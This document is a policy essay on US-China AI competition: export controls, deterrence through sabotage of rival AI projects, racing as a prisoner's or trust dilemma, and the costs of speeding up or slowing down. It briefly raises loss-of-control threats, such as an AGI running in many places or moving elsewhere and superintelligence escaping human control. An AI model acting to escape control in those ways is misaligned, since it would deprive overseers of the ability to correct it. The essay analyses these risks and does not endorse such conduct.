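Critics think Washington overestimates its power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to the ideas that a government can control AI by controlling hardware and that the United States can exploit "choke points" in the technology that other countries need. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls, but the Institute for Progress estimates it at 6.5 months. Even if the lower figure is right, it doesn't show that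 the controls failed, because the lead might have been even smaller without them.

The institute expects a 13-month American lead if China can't distil American models. That lead might be decisive in a fast takeoff, but it would matter much less if AI took 20 years to change an economy. A government that can't tell which to expect has one reason to favour export controls, which is that it can sell chips later but can't get back chips it has already sold. But controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and resuming sales would not undo that.

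### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour deterring bids for dominance over making one. They call their idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to a strategic monopoly, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. The rivals might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

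In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), the options range from diplomacy and faster American research to espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes. When the *South China Morning Post* ran a headline about the strikes, Stokes wrote on X that analysing an option was not the same as recommending it. He considers bombing the option most likely to escalate and doubts that it would work, because an AGI might run in many places or move elsewhere. He wants American intelligence agencies to prepare to steal technology systematically, which they haven't been organized to do for decades.

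A rival can only stop a project it knows about. Stokes thinks AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, electricity and skilled engineers all have civilian uses. Spies inside a lab could learn much more, but the strict security that Aschenbrenner wants would keep them out. A country that protected its AI from theft would therefore also deny its rivals evidence that it wasn't about to overpower them.

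It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Covert sabotage would be an easier decision, though they aren't sure it would work.

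Sabotage might also cause only a delay. If the United States were 6.5 months ahead and a Chinese cyberattack set it back three months, it would still be 3.5 months ahead and have a reason to retaliate. If both sides kept doing this, AI would advance more slowly everywhere, which people worried about losing control of AI might welcome. But engineers would have to wonder whether each strange result came from the AI or from Chinese hackers, which would make safety work harder.

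RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough, but in this game both countries carry it out.

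### Why racing might defeat itself

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose an AI race, that the race might start a war, and that whoever was ahead might lose control of the AI. A war could begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Each government might also misjudge the balance of power, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

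The race could cause a loss of control by leaving less time for safety research and making the two countries less willing to share it. It would also give the most reckless developer too much influence. If five labs each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also the best reason to avoid a race. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, the side that is losing has a strong motive to attack before the race ends. Both sides also have a motive to neglect safety, and the people who control the winning system could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

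Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, and races only because it fears being left behind. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous a government thinks racing is. Suppose an official gives dominating the rival a score of 100, mutual restraint 60, being dominated 20 and a catastrophe zero. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do, and that if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

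| | 10 percent risk of catastrophe | 50 percent risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival holds back | 90 | 50 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 54 | 30 |
| Hold back while the rival races | 18 | 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, racing scores better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With these scores, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint once the risk passes 40 percent, so at 50 percent an agreement could last if each side could check on the other. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about racing, because they may value dominance differently. An official who saw little benefit in dominating China, and scored mutual restraint at 95, would prefer it to racing once the risk passed 5 percent.

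*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that both governments understand what superintelligence would mean. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, since few leaders would attack a rival over something they didn't believe in. But it would also lead policymakers to underestimate the risk of losing control of superintelligence.

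Rendall and colleagues recommend that Washington do more safety work, both at home and with China, and make fewer statements that might provoke a race. They think joint safety research could succeed even if a treaty failed, because it would help whichever country built superintelligence first. This could also be dangerous, since a method that makes an AI obey its owner would work for a dictator as well. They are less hopeful about limits on development. States might refuse the necessary inspections, and better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually, so a treaty might only delay it.

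The two governments also have narrower common interests. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that neither could deal alone with terrorists who used AGI to design weapons, or with AI agents that set off a crisis. A Chinese official could accept this argument without trusting the United States on other issues.

### Whether to speed up

People who agree about the danger of war may still disagree about the speed of AI progress, as Kreps and Brundage do. If Kreps is right that the uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, a treaty that delayed AGI by five years would give the United States and China five more years to suspect each other of cheating. The delay could instead prevent an accident if Brundage is right to worry more about speed.

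Kreps's argument works only if reaching AGI ends the uncertainty, which is doubtful because AGI has no agreed definition and companies keep their best models to themselves. Fast progress would also make intelligence about a rival's AI go out of date sooner. If AI doubled in capability every 0.7 months, a three-month-old report would understate the rival's capability by a factor of nearly 20.

Brundage's argument also has a gap, because slower progress is safer only if somebody uses the extra time. But governments could reduce the uncertainty Kreps worries about without going faster, for example by telling each other about large training runs and letting inspectors check these reports.

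In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. This strategy neither tries to win the race nor restricts the pace of AI. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they add that governments that expect one winner to take everything become unpredictable because they act on fears about an unknown future.

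Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI projects robust, but deterrence by sabotage, the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, requires them to stay vulnerable. A government therefore can't fully follow both plans. If the United States protected its data centres well enough to survive an attack, China could no longer count on stopping an American bid for dominance, so protection that reassures American planners might alarm Chinese ones.

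### Competing over an ordinary technology

On the normal-technology view, Washington should worry less about who trains the best model and more about who uses AI well. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China. These include putting AI to work in the economy and in national security agencies, and shaping the AI systems that other countries adopt. A country could be ahead in one race and behind in another.

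China has large advantages besides its industrial robots. The Cipher Brief points out that it adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Chinese companies also compete on price, and many people abroad want a cheap model that is good enough. The article concludes that keeping chips from China won't offset such strengths, and that American policy neglects the workers AI will displace. China's strengths would help it use AI widely, but they don't show how much it is gaining from AI so far.

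Using AI well also means limiting the harm it does. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, such as better cyber defences, because it helps no matter which country's AI causes the harm. Daniel Remler of CNAS considers the spread of Chinese models dangerous however far ahead American models are. A hacker could download a capable Chinese model and do damage with it even if a better American one existed.

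Stokes's work on AGI sits between the normal-technology and dominance views. He argues that being first would not automatically make a country supreme, because it would still have to turn AGI into practical power. Il Quotidiano del Sud lists the five ways he thinks AGI could change the balance:

- faster growth and greater industrial capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe
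- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of AI systems
- wider political effects

The last two could easily weaken the country that developed AGI first. If AGI doubled China's factory output but put 100 million people out of work, exports might boom while the government lost control of its cities.

Stokes also says that China has not formally made AGI a national goal, although its 15th Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards it. China is investing heavily in robots that learn from the physical world, which some researchers consider an alternative route to general intelligence. American analysts who look only for huge language models might miss this work.

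A short lead can be useful even when rivals copy quickly. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that breakthroughs will soon reach America's rivals, so the U.S. government must learn to turn them into security capabilities first. In one of its examples, two security firms used AI to find weaknesses in PHP, software that runs an estimated 70 percent of the world's websites. A government that learned of such flaws a week early could repair its own systems or break into other people's. Doing this repeatedly for years might give a country a real advantage, even without superintelligence.

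Segal thinks that if models keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and would transform the whole strategic landscape. If they don't, he still expects AI to have a large effect on geopolitics. In both cases he wants Washington to work closely with the AI companies without slowing or politicizing their work. That advice fits the dominance and normal-technology views better than the loss-of-control view, under which the goal may be to slow the companies down.

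### The cost of being wrong

A government has to choose before it knows which view is right. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, compares seven strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions. Committing too early or waiting too long closes off options. Officials' assumptions also affect how carefully they decide. In an exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

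If the United States acts on the dominance view and AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the country will have spent too much on giant training runs and too little on getting AI into use, and other countries may have built their systems on Chinese models. A rich country can recover from that, provided the race hasn't started a war. But if superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable, racing may have left too little time to discover that safely.

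Acting on the normal-technology view does little harm if that view is right. If the dominance view is right, the United States will have sold chips and published models that it can't take back, and it might need years to build new chip factories and secure its labs. Chinese leaders face the same risk, because a policy of spreading AI through factories and copying American advances works well only while Americans keep publishing and selling their best models. If AI escapes human control, better cyber defences would help at first, but they might not hold against a superintelligence.

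Slowing down for fear of losing control has two main drawbacks. The first is that a rival might cheat. China could erase an American lead of several months and move ahead if it kept a secret project going while the United States honored its promises. Better inspections would reduce this danger but probably not remove it.

A delay would also make people wait for the benefits of AI. If the 15 percent productivity gain that Goldman expects arrived evenly over ten years, a one-year delay would cost the United States about 1.5 percent of GDP in each of ten years, or roughly $5 trillion in total. American regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million. By that standard, the delay would be worth its cost if it made an AI disaster that killed all Americans about a tenth of a percentage point less likely. This calculation leaves out the risk of being overtaken and the people who would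 die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped to discover. Nobody has shown that a year's delay would reduce the risk of disaster by even a tenth of a point. But someone who thinks the risk is several percent, and that another year of safety work would remove a noticeable part of it, should not find the economic cost decisive.

Some measures would risk little under any of the three views. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes more openness from AI companies, stronger defences against AI-driven disruptions, technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. Extending the lead is harder to call low-regret, because China might respond by racing harder. Verification is a better candidate. Engineers would need to develop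 and test inspection methods years before anyone signed a treaty, and if no treaty followed, the government would have lost little more than the cost of the research.
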